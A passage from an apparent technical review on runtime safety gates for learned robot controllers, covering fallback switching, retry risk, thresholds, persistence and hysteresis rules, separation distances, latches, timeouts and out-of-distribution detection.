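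The second machine in the Nesti experiments was a wheeled rover with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It had to drive about 20 m along a laboratory corridor with two bends. The monitor uses three lidar distances, straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side, and defines three zones around the rover. When an obstacle is in the outer zone, the fallback limits speed to 1.5 m/s, and in the middle zone to 1 m/s. When an obstacle is in the inner zone, the rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the rover continues. The monitor does not use the camera, because distances estimated from images have larger errors and usually require a learned model.

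The team ordered the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones slowed it enough to stop before contact. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They also simulated an attacker who doubled the neural network's requested speed, raising the maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more and entered the outer zones in the bends, but the fallback limited its speed and it reached the end without a safety stop.

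These demonstrations cover individual runs and give no failure rate. The simulated attack changed only the requested speed, so it did not test whether an intruder could break out of the rich domain. The team also kept the side zones small, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. Small zones were acceptable with a network that normally drives at 1 m/s or less, but they make safety at the sides depend partly on the controller that the architecture is designed not to rely on.

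### More than one fallback

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built the one-step prediction that Nesti and colleagues had omitted, and gave the gate two fallbacks to choose from. Their robot has to stay within 1 m of a planned path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. Both fallbacks steer the robot back to the path instead of stopping it. They use the same simple control law, but one drives at up to 1.0 m/s and the other at up to 1.5 m/s. The slower one can recover from more situations.

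Before the robot drives, a program divides the possible errors in position and heading into small cells. For each cell, it calculates where the fallback could take the robot, and it accepts the cell if every trajectory stays within 1 m of the path and ends close to it. Recovery depends on how sharply the path bends, so the program repeats this for different ranges of curvature, which takes about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. While driving, the robot only has to look up which cells are safe for the bends ahead.

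Every 0.05 seconds, the gate predicts where the proposed command would take the robot. If at least one fallback can recover from there, the gate lets the command through and stores that fallback. If none can, the gate blocks the command and activates the fallback it stored at the previous step. The robot therefore always has a fallback proven to work from its present situation, as long as the prediction is right. During the recovery, the gate may switch to a faster fallback once the robot reaches a situation that the faster one can handle.

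To test this, the researchers injected faults, for example by reversing the steering for three seconds. The table gives the largest deviation from the path across all the configurations they tried, which used predictions of different lengths. The paths were circular in the simulation with slip and noise and in the tests on the real robot.

| Prediction | Idealised simulation | Simulation with slip and noise | Real robot |
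|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In the idealised simulation, which uses the same equations as the proof, a one-step prediction kept the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same rule let it stray more than 11 m. The equations leave out wheel slip and the motors' response time, so by the time the gate detected a problem one step ahead, the robot was already outside the real recoverable set. A 15-step prediction kept it within the limit in every configuration, through 70 interventions. But Jäger and colleagues found the 15-step horizon by trial, so the evidence for the real robot comes from testing rather than proof.

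The case for several fallbacks is also weaker on hardware. In the idealised simulation, having two fallbacks gave the uncertified controller slightly more freedom, letting it drift 0.44 m on average before the gate intervened, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the fallbacks on their own. On the real robot, with a 10-step prediction, the pair broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions and the single fallbacks in none of 86. Jäger and colleagues trace these violations to direct switches to the faster fallback during a recovery. Each transition that an extra fallback adds needs its own evidence.

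In a final test, a neural network trained to imitate a human driver steered the robot around an urban track three times. The gate intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path. The researchers used a 12-step prediction. They had not tried that length on the circles, where 10 steps had failed and 15 had worked. The gate's decisions took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most, well within the 50-millisecond control period.

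### A car with two driving systems

DRIVE AV, the driver-assistance software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, is a production system with a similar structure. According to its maker, NVIDIA, a learned end-to-end system does the core driving, while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and keeps the car within defined safety limits. On its product page, NVIDIA calls the classical perception and planning software safety-certified and says that the learned side runs Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts, which may be the monitor, though the name alone isn't enough to confirm it.

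NVIDIA's announcement does not explain how the car chooses between the two systems when they disagree. Without knowing that rule, an outsider cannot tell whether the switch comes early enough, or whether the classical system takes over completely or only limits the learned one. NVIDIA says that the redundancy extends to sensing, planning and execution, and it advertises the car's top safety award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme. The award rates the whole car, including its crash protection, so it does not show how well the arbitration works. The CLA's system is also level 2, so a human driver must supervise it and can intervene, whereas a warehouse robot has no one on board to do this.

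### When the planner may try again

In the original Simplex designs, one controller proposes one command at a time. Modern planners often generate many candidate movements, submit one to a checker, and submit another if the checker rejects it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a draft preprint with mathematical results but no experiments, shows how these repeated submissions undermine a checker that looks reliable.

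Suppose the checker wrongly admits 5% of dangerous proposals, and the robot is in a situation where every proposal is dangerous. The planner keeps trying until one gets through. If the checker's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ proposals gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k,$$

which is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. The planner doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen. It only has to be persistent. Independence is an assumption, though. If the checker makes the same mistake about every proposal, retrying adds nothing and the risk stays at 5%. In the worst case, the errors never overlap and the risks add up to 50% after 10 tries and to certainty after 20. A learned checker that judges different movements from the same image is probably somewhere in between, and its 5% error rate doesn't tell the designer where.

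Wan and colleagues determine the set of permitted actions before looking at any proposal, and control the probability that this set contains any dangerous actions. They prove that this probability equals the worst-case risk, where the planner always picks a dangerous action if the set contains one. The planner can only choose from the same set, however often it retries.

When a gate has fixed modes, repeating a request doesn't change the limit. In SLOW, the warehouse robot may drive at no more than 0.3 m/s, even if the planner requests 1 m/s fifty times. But each new risk score is another chance for an error to release the robot from STOP, because the robot leaves STOP as soon as one score is 0.7 or less, and a new score arrives ten times a second. If a person is standing in front of the robot and each score has an independent 5% chance of being 0.7 or less, the robot has about a 40% chance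 of starting to move within one second.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole working day. Wan and colleagues bound the probability of any violation by adding up the risks of the individual decisions, plus the remaining risk $\eta$ that the fallback's own proof is wrong:

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta.$$

A gate that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of permitting a dangerous action, the bound is 3.6% per hour, or 29% for an eight-hour shift, before adding $\eta$. The true risk may be much lower, since mistakes tend to come in clusters, but the designer cannot claim that without further evidence. An hourly bound of one in a million would require a risk per decision of about 3 in 100 billion, which is far too low for anyone to confirm by testing a camera model on images.

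The designer can avoid the sum by making one claim about the whole hour instead of a separate claim for each moment. For example, the claim could be that the true positions of the robot and people stay within the estimated ranges throughout, with a probability of 99.99%. The gate then permits only actions that are safe for every position in those ranges. This check is deterministic, so it adds no risk, and the total is 0.01% plus $\eta$. The guarantee then depends on the claim about the estimated ranges, which is hard to justify for people seen by a camera.

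If the conditions hold, the bound stays the same when someone retrains or replaces the planner, which is the main attraction of the architecture. A poor planner makes the robot stop more often but doesn't make it less safe. The guarantee requires the monitor's error rate to hold for any planner. Wan and colleagues warn that statistical limits calibrated on one planner's drives, as in many conformal methods, do not ensure this by themselves. A learned risk score has the same weakness. For example, if a new planner takes corners more tightly, the camera sees people from angles that were rare in the old data, and the measured error rate may no longer apply.

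The argument also fails if the planner can influence its own supervision. A rule that skips the check when the planner reports high confidence lets confident mistakes bypass the gate, even though most confident proposals are probably fine. The planner may safely narrow the permitted set, but it must have no way to widen it.

### Situations that look the same

The same preprint proves a limit that applies to every gate, learned or not. Imagine that an opaque plastic curtain hangs across a warehouse aisle. Driving through is fine if nobody is behind it and dangerous if somebody is. Three numbers describe the robot's position:

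- $\alpha$ is the probability that the gate lets the robot through when somebody is there.
- $\beta$ is the probability that it refuses when nobody is there.
- $\delta$ measures how well the sensors can distinguish the two cases. It is the largest difference that any yes-or-no test on the sensor data can achieve between them, so 0 means that the data look exactly alike and 1 means that a perfect test exists.

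The gate's decision is itself a yes-or-no test on the sensor data. The probability of letting the robot through can therefore differ by at most $\delta$ between the two cases. When nobody is there, this probability is $1 - \beta$, and when somebody is, it is at most $\alpha$. So

$$1 - \beta \le \alpha + \delta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

If the camera sees only the curtain, $\delta$ is 0. A gate that wrongly lets the robot through at most 5% of the time must then refuse at least 95% of the harmless crossings. If a microphone that sometimes picks up footsteps raises $\delta$ to 0.1, the gate must still refuse at least 85% of them. To refuse only 10% at the same level of safety, the sensors would need a $\delta$ of at least 0.85.

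A better model or threshold cannot solve this, because the information isn't in the data. If a robot either stops at every curtain or occasionally drives into people, further training on data from the same sensors may be wasted effort. Observing for longer helps only if the sensors pick up some difference between a curtain and a person.

The robot can still pass a curtain safely if the designer rules out the dangerous case in advance, say with a locked door that keeps people out of the aisle while the robot is working. It can also pass if it has an action that is safe in both cases, such as pushing through so slowly and gently that contact would do no harm. Otherwise it has to use its fallback and wait or call someone, because it cannot reliably decide which case it is in from data that look the same. Wan and colleagues treat classical Simplex as the special case in which the monitor observes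 the full state, so the problem doesn't arise. Sha and colleagues had made this assumption in 1995.

### What model checking proves

Engineers can prove much more about the state machine itself. A model checker is a program that explores every sequence of events a finite model allows and tests whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the program outputs a sequence that violates it. For the warehouse robot, an engineer might check that no transition leads directly from WAIT FOR RESET to NORMAL. The table has this property with either the original reset guard or the repaired one, which also requires a low score.

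A model checker can also search for dead ends. The warehouse robot's model has none in the strict sense, because every state has some sequence of events that leads back to NORMAL. But if the engineer checks the stronger property that the robot always gets back to work eventually, the checker will find a counterexample. The score stays at 0.8, the robot goes from STOP to WAIT FOR RESET after 30 seconds, and the repaired guard then rejects every press of the button. A life-size poster of a person on the wall could cause this. The repair that stopped the robot from creeping towards people also stops anyone from using the button to free it when it is in front of the poster, so the designer needs to add another way out, such as a manual steering mode.

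These proofs treat the score as an input that can take any value at any time. They therefore hold however badly the camera model behaves, but they also cannot show that the score is right. If the engineer adds a variable for a person in danger and assumes that the score is always above 0.7 when someone is in danger, the model checker will prove that the robot stops for people in danger, but the proof does not test that assumption.

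The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about verification in general. Proven properties of a component provide practical assurance only if someone connects them to the requirements of the whole system. The agenda recommends that a perception model output, along with a label or number, how uncertain the result is, where and when it is valid, and whether the conditions for trusting it hold, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. A state machine can use this information, for example by treating "unknown" like a high score. This closes some gaps, but the model's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be wrong.

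A gate responds to perceived conditions, which may differ from the real ones without any component detecting the difference. The warehouse robot goes to WAIT FOR RESET if no new score arrives for half a second, which is supposed to catch a broken camera. Suppose the camera freezes but its software keeps sending the last image with a new time stamp. The model then produces a new score ten times a second, always 0.1, because the last image showed an empty aisle. Every guard works as the model checker proved, but the robot drives at full speed with no current image of the aisle.

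## Setting the threshold and the timing of a switch

The warehouse robot slows down above a score of 0.3 and stops above 0.7, but nothing so far justifies either number. A designer has to justify them and decide how many high readings trigger a switch, how soon the robot may switch back, and how long it may keep driving on an old score. Each setting is a trade-off between false stops and missed hazards, and a delay in slowing or stopping also lets the robot get closer to a person.

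### A threshold based on costs

Suppose the score is calibrated and equals the probability $p$ that the robot will cause harm if it carries on. Let $C_{\text{miss}}$ be the cost of that harm and $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of a false stop. Assume also that stopping in time prevents the harm and that a justified stop costs nothing. Carrying on then has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}$. The robot should stop when

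$$p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > p^* = \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold $p^*$ is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If a miss is 2,000 times as bad, the threshold roughly halves.

The formula also gives the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. If the warehouse robot's score were a probability, a threshold of 0.7 would imply that a false stop is 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as bad as hitting someone. ILeSiA's threshold of 0.5 would imply that the two are equally bad. Thresholds this high make sense only if the score is not a probability, and the designer then has to measure how often a score of 0.7 coincides with danger.

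Calibration is hard to measure near a threshold of 0.001. A common check sorts scores into ten bins, each 0.1 wide, so all the scores near the threshold fall in the lowest bin. A model can pass this check and still be wrong by a factor of ten there. Suppose a designer collects 1,000 independent frames with scores near 0.001 and finds no hazards. The true rate could still be 0.003, because a rate that high produces no hazards in 1,000 frames about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.001, the designer needs about 3,000 independent frames without a hazard. Consecutive frames are not independent, since 3,000 of them cover only five minutes of driving past the same racks.

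A robot with a SLOW state needs two thresholds. Suppose slowing down unnecessarily causes a loss of 0.1 units, and slowing down when there is a real hazard prevents 90% of the harm. Slowing down then has a lower expected loss than carrying on above a probability of about 0.0001, and stopping has a lower expected loss than slowing down above about 0.009. Without the SLOW state, the robot would stop at 0.001, so adding the state lets it respond to lower risks and stop less often. But if slowing down prevents only half of the harm, the upper threshold falls to about 0.002, so the designer needs to know how much harm slowing down prevents.

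Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can set a threshold that meets a given error rate, but someone still has to decide which error rate is acceptable.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose one minute in 1,000 contains a hazard, and the gate fires in 99% of the hazardous minutes and 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 minutes of work, the 100 hazardous minutes produce 99 alarms and the 99,900 harmless ones produce 999. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

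These stops are still worthwhile under the cost rule. The robot makes about ten false stops for each hazard it detects. Those ten stops cost 10 units in total, and detecting the hazard saves 1,000. But a worker who sees that many needless stops may start pressing the reset button without looking, or ask for a higher threshold. The designer should include this effect in the cost of a false stop. For half of the alarms to be real, the gate would have to fire in only about 0.1% of harmless minutes.

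Published test results can hide this problem, because researchers often test monitors on equal numbers of successes and failures. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that uses a vision-language-action policy's internal activations to estimate how much of the task remains, and fires when the robot falls too far behind schedule. They tested it in simulation on 300 successful and 300 failed runs. With a threshold that raised a false alarm in 5% of the successful runs, it detected 64% of the failures, so about 93% of its alarms were correct. If only one run in a hundred failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 11% of its alarms correct.

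The timing of alarms also matters. The monitor had detected 19% of the failures halfway through the run and 54% three quarters of the way through. A competing monitor, SAFE-MLP, detected more failures by the end (77%) but only 8% by the halfway point. SAFE-MLP is better for sorting finished runs into good and bad, but an alarm that comes after the robot has dropped the box can't prevent the drop. Bhardwaj and colleagues aim to minimise the false-alarm rate plus $\lambda$ times the average detection time, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to delay. This average includes only detected failures, so it can improve when the monitor misses failures that are slow to show. A designer should therefore also set a minimum for the share of failures detected in time.

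### Waiting for several high readings

If 0.1% of harmless frames score above the threshold, the warehouse robot's 36,000 frames an hour produce 36 false alarms, and the robot may stop for each one. The usual remedy is a persistence rule, which requires the score to stay above the threshold for several readings in a row, say three, before the robot switches.

If the errors are independent, requiring three alarm frames in a row before stopping almost eliminates false stops. The probability of three consecutive false alarms is 0.001³, or one in a billion, which amounts to one false stop in about 28,000 hours of driving.

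But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If a flapping plastic sheet looks like a person in one frame, it probably still does a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false frame is followed by another with probability 0.8. False frames then come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so the 36 false frames form about 7.2 runs an hour. A run reaches three frames with probability 0.8² = 0.64, which gives

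$$7.2 \times 0.64 \approx 4.6 \text{ false stops an hour.}$$

This is about 130,000 times the rate if the errors were independent, although the error rate per frame is the same. The designer therefore has to use recordings from the real warehouse to measure how long false readings last. A persistence rule removes brief errors, such as a flash of glare, but has little effect on a sheet that looks like a person for two seconds.

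The rule also delays real stops. The third reading comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a single low reading restarts the count. If the model detects a person in 90% of frames, independently each time, the first three readings are all high only 73% of the time, and the robot waits longer than 0.2 seconds in the other 27%. A rule that requires three high readings out of the last five can still trigger a stop after a low reading, but it allows some false stops that the stricter rule would prevent.

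### What a delay costs in metres

Standards for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, use a formula to convert delays into a protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, and Marvel and Norcross (2016) examine its inputs in detail in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*. It is now part of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot cells, whose 2025 edition covers the separation distance in Annex L (ISO, 2025). The annex is normative, so complying with the standard requires following it.

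*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes out the formula from the technical specification:

$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

The first term is how far the person walks, at speed $v_h$, during the robot's reaction time $T_r$ and stopping time $T_s$. The second is how far the robot travels at speed $v_r$ before it begins to brake, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. The rest are allowances: $C$ for how far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it, $Z_d$ for errors in the person's measured position, and $Z_r$ for errors in the robot's.

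For a walking person, engineers usually assume 1.6 m/s. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) traces this value to ISO 13855, which also specifies 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds, and has better brakes than before, so that it stops in 0.4 seconds over 0.2 m. With allowances of 0.3 m in total, the distance is

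$$1.6 \times 0.7 + 1.0 \times 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.92\ \text{m}.$$

The persistence rule raises the reaction time to 0.5 seconds:

$$1.6 \times 0.9 + 1.0 \times 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.44\ \text{m}.$$

The gap between the person and the robot shrinks by 26 cm every tenth of a second, because both are moving. If the designer adds the rule but still triggers the stop at 1.92 m, the allowances do not cover the extra distance, and a person who keeps walking towards the robot will reach it while it is still moving at about 0.3 m/s. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar built-in delay, during which the software suppressed braking for one second.

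The table shows how the distance depends on the robot's speed and brakes, with the same reaction times and allowances.

| Speed and braking | One high reading | Three high readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s, brakes at 2.5 m/s² | 1.92 m | 2.44 m |
| 1.0 m/s, brakes at 1.0 m/s² | 3.18 m | 3.70 m |
| 0.3 m/s, brakes at 2.5 m/s² | 1.08 m | 1.46 m |

The designer can avoid most of this drawback by having the robot slow down at the first high reading and stop at the third. With the better brakes, slowing from 1.0 to 0.3 m/s takes 0.28 seconds. The third reading comes after 0.2 seconds, while the robot is still braking, so it keeps braking to a standstill. It stops where it would have stopped without the persistence rule, and 1.92 m is enough again. The robot still loses speed briefly at each run of false frames, about seven times an hour in the example. This works only if the robot brakes as hard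 to slow down as to stop, its load can withstand that braking, and a low reading in between doesn't release the brakes.

These distances depend heavily on the assumptions. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* arrives at only 0.35 m for a small workspace with a slow arm, partly because it assumes that people move at 0.8 m/s. At 1.6 m/s, the distance would be 0.53 m. A humanoid's stopping time depends on how it balances and where it is in its step, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* treats the distance as a bound based on the worst measured stop. The warehouse robot's designer can use the formula as good practice but can't assume that the standard covers the robot. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robot itself, excludes applications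 with mobile platforms.

Designers should measure the reaction time up to the physical effect, since the software may account for very little of it. In *Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot arm switched controllers in under 0.1 milliseconds in each of 100 trials, but took 122 milliseconds on average to relieve the force after an unexpected collision. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) accounts for the duration of the switch in the trigger. Its algorithm forecasts the robot's motion and finds the first moment at which a switch of known duration would no longer end inside the safe region, so that the robot can switch before then.

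Large distances also reduce productivity. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an arm working near people for 15,000 seconds. Under a standard speed limit, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed, the arm completed 41 rounds of its task. With a controller that also used the person's measured acceleration, it completed 994. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of better prediction because only the second controller could swerve off its path. Swerving also creates hazards in a crowded workplace.

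### Chattering and hysteresis

Suppose the robot stops when the score is above 0.6 and resumes when it is 0.6 or less. A worker stands at the edge of the camera's view, and the next six scores are 0.55, 0.62, 0.58, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.61. The robot stops three times and resumes twice in half a second, although nothing in the warehouse has changed. Control engineers call this chattering. It wears out brakes and can shake a load loose, and people nearby cannot tell what the robot will do next.

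With hysteresis, the robot stops when the score rises above 0.6 but resumes only when it falls below 0.3, so the same six scores cause one switch. *Eureka* (2026), which concerns software agents that switch between two ways of working, gives a general explanation of repeated switching. The system has only an estimate of the true value, and if switches in both directions share a threshold, small errors in that estimate are enough to make the system oscillate. The paper also cites earlier work in control theory, including Efimov, Panteley and Loria's 2009 analysis of supervisors with hysteresis.

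The gap between the thresholds should exceed the full range of the noise. If the error never exceeds 0.05 in either direction, a gap of more than 0.10 prevents chattering as long as the true danger stays constant. In the example, an exit threshold of 0.5 would have been low enough. A wider gap protects better against noise but can keep the robot stopped unnecessarily. If the exit threshold is below 0.4 and a permanent shadow keeps the score at 0.4 in one aisle, a robot that stops there for a passing worker will not resume by itself after the worker leaves.

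A sliding speed limit also avoids chattering where the robot can measure distances directly. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm slows in proportion to how far a person has moved into the warning field, and stops when the person reaches the edge of the protective field.

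### Minimum dwell times

Hysteresis can also guarantee a minimum time between switches. If the score can change by at most 1 per second, it takes at least 0.3 seconds to cross a gap of 0.3 between the two thresholds. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a general version of this for a score that varies smoothly with the state of the system. A learned risk score often doesn't vary smoothly. It can jump from 0.2 to 0.9 between two frames when a worker steps out from behind a rack, and back again if the model stops detecting them. The designer then needs a timer that keeps the robot in a state for a minimum time, called the dwell time.

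Control theory has a second reason for dwell times, which is that switching too quickly between two good controllers can make a system unstable. After a switch, the robot's deviation from its intended motion may grow for a moment before the new controller reduces it. Suppose that $t$ steps after a switch the deviation is at most $\kappa\rho^t$ times what it was, where $\kappa$ is greater than 1 and $\rho$ is less than 1, plus the effect of outside disturbances. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) keeps such a system bounded with a filter that enforces a dwell time of

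$$\tau > \frac{\log \kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

steps. This is the condition for $\kappa\rho^\tau$ to be less than 1, so that each stay reduces the deviation overall. With $\kappa = 3$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the minimum is 11 steps. If the robot switched every five steps instead, the bound on the deviation would grow by a factor of 1.8 with each switch. Dwell times can also differ between states. The algorithm in *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates a separate minimum for each pair of consecutive modes while it is still learning how the system responds.

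A safety gate cannot adopt these rules unchanged, because they impose a minimum stay in every mode, including the normal one. If the warehouse robot had to stay in NORMAL for 11 steps, or 1.1 seconds, a worker who stepped out just after it resumed would have no protection for that time. The dwell time should apply only to leaving a cautious state. Letting the robot enter a cautious state without delay is usually harmless if it has wheels, since each stop brings it to rest. A robot that balances may still be wobbling from one switch when the next one comes, so its designer has to test rapid sequences of switches separately.

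For the same reason, persistence is more useful for leaving STOP than for entering it. The robot keeps moving while it waits to stop, but waiting to resume only delays its work. Suppose again that a person is in front of the stopped robot and 5% of the scores are wrongly low, but that each low score is now followed by another with probability 0.8. If one low score releases the robot, it starts moving about once every ten seconds. If release takes 20 low scores in a row, or about two seconds, it starts moving about once every 12 minutes. This is about 70 times less often, but still far too often for a robot that relies on this camera alone, so it needs a second sensor, such as a laser scanner, to confirm that the way is clear.

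### Latches and resets

Unlike a dwell time, which ends by itself, a latch keeps the robot in a state until someone deliberately resets it, however low the score falls. WAIT FOR RESET is a latch, and so is the rover's innermost zone in the experiments by Nesti and colleagues.

Latches are appropriate when sensor data can't show whether the danger has passed. After a collision, for example, the injured person may be lying under the robot, out of the camera's view, while the risk score is low because the aisle ahead is empty. Latches are also appropriate after repeated stops. If the robot has stopped five times in ten minutes, something is wrong with either the aisle or the model, and a person should find out which.

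Latching every stop would be impractical. If 20 robots each make 4.6 false stops an hour and each reset takes two minutes, the resets would occupy about three people full time. Those people would soon stop checking the aisle before pressing the button.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has a clause on restart interlocks and resets, and an informative annex on implementing them. Hartmann and colleagues list the restart interlock, which prevents a machine from restarting by itself, among the safety functions that this edition newly defines. For a robot with a learned gate, the designer also has to decide who may reset it.

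The person who resets the robot should be able to see everywhere it could move, including underneath and behind it. A remote operator who sees only the robot's camera image has the same blind spots as the model that caused the problem. The reset button should be out of reach from inside the danger area, so that nobody can restart the robot while standing in front of it. Pressing the button should only permit movement, and starting work should require a separate command. The controller should respond to a new press, not to a button that someone has taped down. The robot's policy should have no access to the reset.

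### Late and missing scores

Gao and colleagues count outdated state estimates, sensor failures and failed handovers between controllers among a robot's operational hazards. A gate therefore needs a rule for what the robot does when it has no current score. The worst rule is to keep using the last score, because it may have come from an image of a harmless scene.

The warehouse robot goes to WAIT FOR RESET after half a second without a new score. In that time, the robot and a person walking towards it close a gap of 1.3 m. The six-tonne robot of Heydari Shahna and colleagues also allows half a second without a position signal, but at its top speed of 0.25 m/s it covers only 12.5 cm. Designers should therefore choose a timeout according to how far the robot and nearby people can move before it expires. For the warehouse robot, a timeout of 0.2 seconds would reduce the distance from 1.3 m to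 0.52 m, but a busy processor would then cause more false stops. As with the persistence rule, the designer can make the robot respond in stages, slowing down after one missing score and stopping after two.

A late score is harder to notice than a missing one. If the model takes 0.4 seconds to process each image but works on several at once, ten scores still arrive every second, each based on where people were 0.4 seconds earlier. The guard should therefore check when the camera took the image rather than when the score arrived. This check misses a frozen camera that keeps sending the same image with new time stamps. Sensor noise always makes successive images from a working camera differ slightly, even in an empty aisle, so the controller can treat several identical images in a row as a fault.

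Once the controller detects a fault, it has to choose a response. The controller by Parma and colleagues brakes as hard as the motors allow when sensor delays or sudden obstacles leave it with no command that meets all its limits. This is sensible for an arm bolted to the ceiling and for the warehouse robot, but a balancing robot or a drone needs a fallback that works without the missing sensor. The handover can also fail, for instance if the program that runs the fallback has crashed. The gate should therefore require a confirmation from the fallback within a few milliseconds and, if none comes, use a last resort that needs no software, such as spring-loaded brakes that close when the power is cut.

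## When the situation is unlike the training data

A model can give a wrong risk score when the scene is unlike its training images. The score may be 0.001 while a person is standing in front of the robot. A timeout or a check for identical images can catch a broken camera, but neither catches this error, because the camera is working and the score arrives on time.

### Why the score can be confidently wrong

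Most classifiers end by adding up evidence and squeezing the total, $z$, into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the outline of an upright person raises $z$ in the warehouse model, and large flat brown surfaces lower it because they were nearly always stacked boxes in the training images. An empty aisle gives $z = -3$ and a score of 0.047. A worker now walks towards the robot carrying a big sheet of cardboard. The sheet hides the worker's outline and fills more of the picture with flat brown than any training image did, so $z$ falls to −7 and the score to 0.0009, which indicates less risk than the score for the empty aisle.

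Training doesn't prevent this, because developers adjust the model until its output matches the labels on the training images, and a wrong score for the cardboard doesn't affect that match. The formula continues the trend from the training images, so the more an image has of a feature that indicated safety there, the closer its score gets to 0. In a neural network, the trend can change direction many times where there is data, but the most common kind of network consists of linear pieces, and far from the data the last piece continues indefinitely. The model also has no output for "neither". A score near 0 means that the image is more like the safe examples than the risky ones, which can be true even if it is unlike all of them.

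Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. To slow down for the worker with the cardboard, the robot would need a threshold below 0.0009, and it would then slow down in every empty aisle. Recalibrating the score on familiar images doesn't help either, because the hazard rate among those images can't be used to estimate the rate among images with cardboard. The designer needs another signal that shows when the score is unreliable.

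### Four ways to notice

One option is to measure how far the new image is from the training data. The designer doesn't compare pixels but features, the numbers to which a network reduces an image before it computes its answer. After passing the training data through the network once to find the features' average $\mu$ and their covariance $\Sigma$ (how much they vary, separately and together), the designer can calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance of any new features $f$:

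$$D^2 = (f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu).$$

This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If the features are uncorrelated, one that usually varies by 10 and is now off by 5 adds 0.25, while one that usually varies by 0.1 and is off by 0.5 adds 25.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance for vision-language-action policies. The policies tested generate movements from random noise, which would make the features vary even in an unchanging scene, so the monitor uses the same noise every time. The method can fail because the network learned its features for a different purpose. If those features don't distinguish a grey sack from a worker crouching under a grey blanket, the distance stays small. ILeSiA had a similar problem when compression removed the peg from its images.

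Another option is to train several models from different random starting points and check whether they agree. Training pushes them towards the same answers on the training images but not elsewhere. Five models might score the worker with the cardboard at 0.02, 0.05, 0.61, 0.03 and 0.40. The average of 0.22 is below the threshold for slowing down, but the spread is a warning that the scene may be unlike the training data. To be safer, the guard could use the highest score instead of the average. Five models need five times the computation, and if they all learned from the same images that flat brown surfaces are safe, they may all be wrong. A related method draws many possible movements from a single policy and measures how much they differ. Seligmann and colleagues tested versions with 32 samples per step, but only on recordings, because these versions were too slow for live control.

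The designer can also compare a policy's successive plans. Many policies plan, say, 20 movements, carry out the first ten and then plan again, so the last ten movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first ten of the new one. In a familiar situation the two nearly match. If the old plan goes left around a box and the new one goes right, something is wrong. For one direction of movement and $m$ overlapping positions, Seligmann and colleagues calculate

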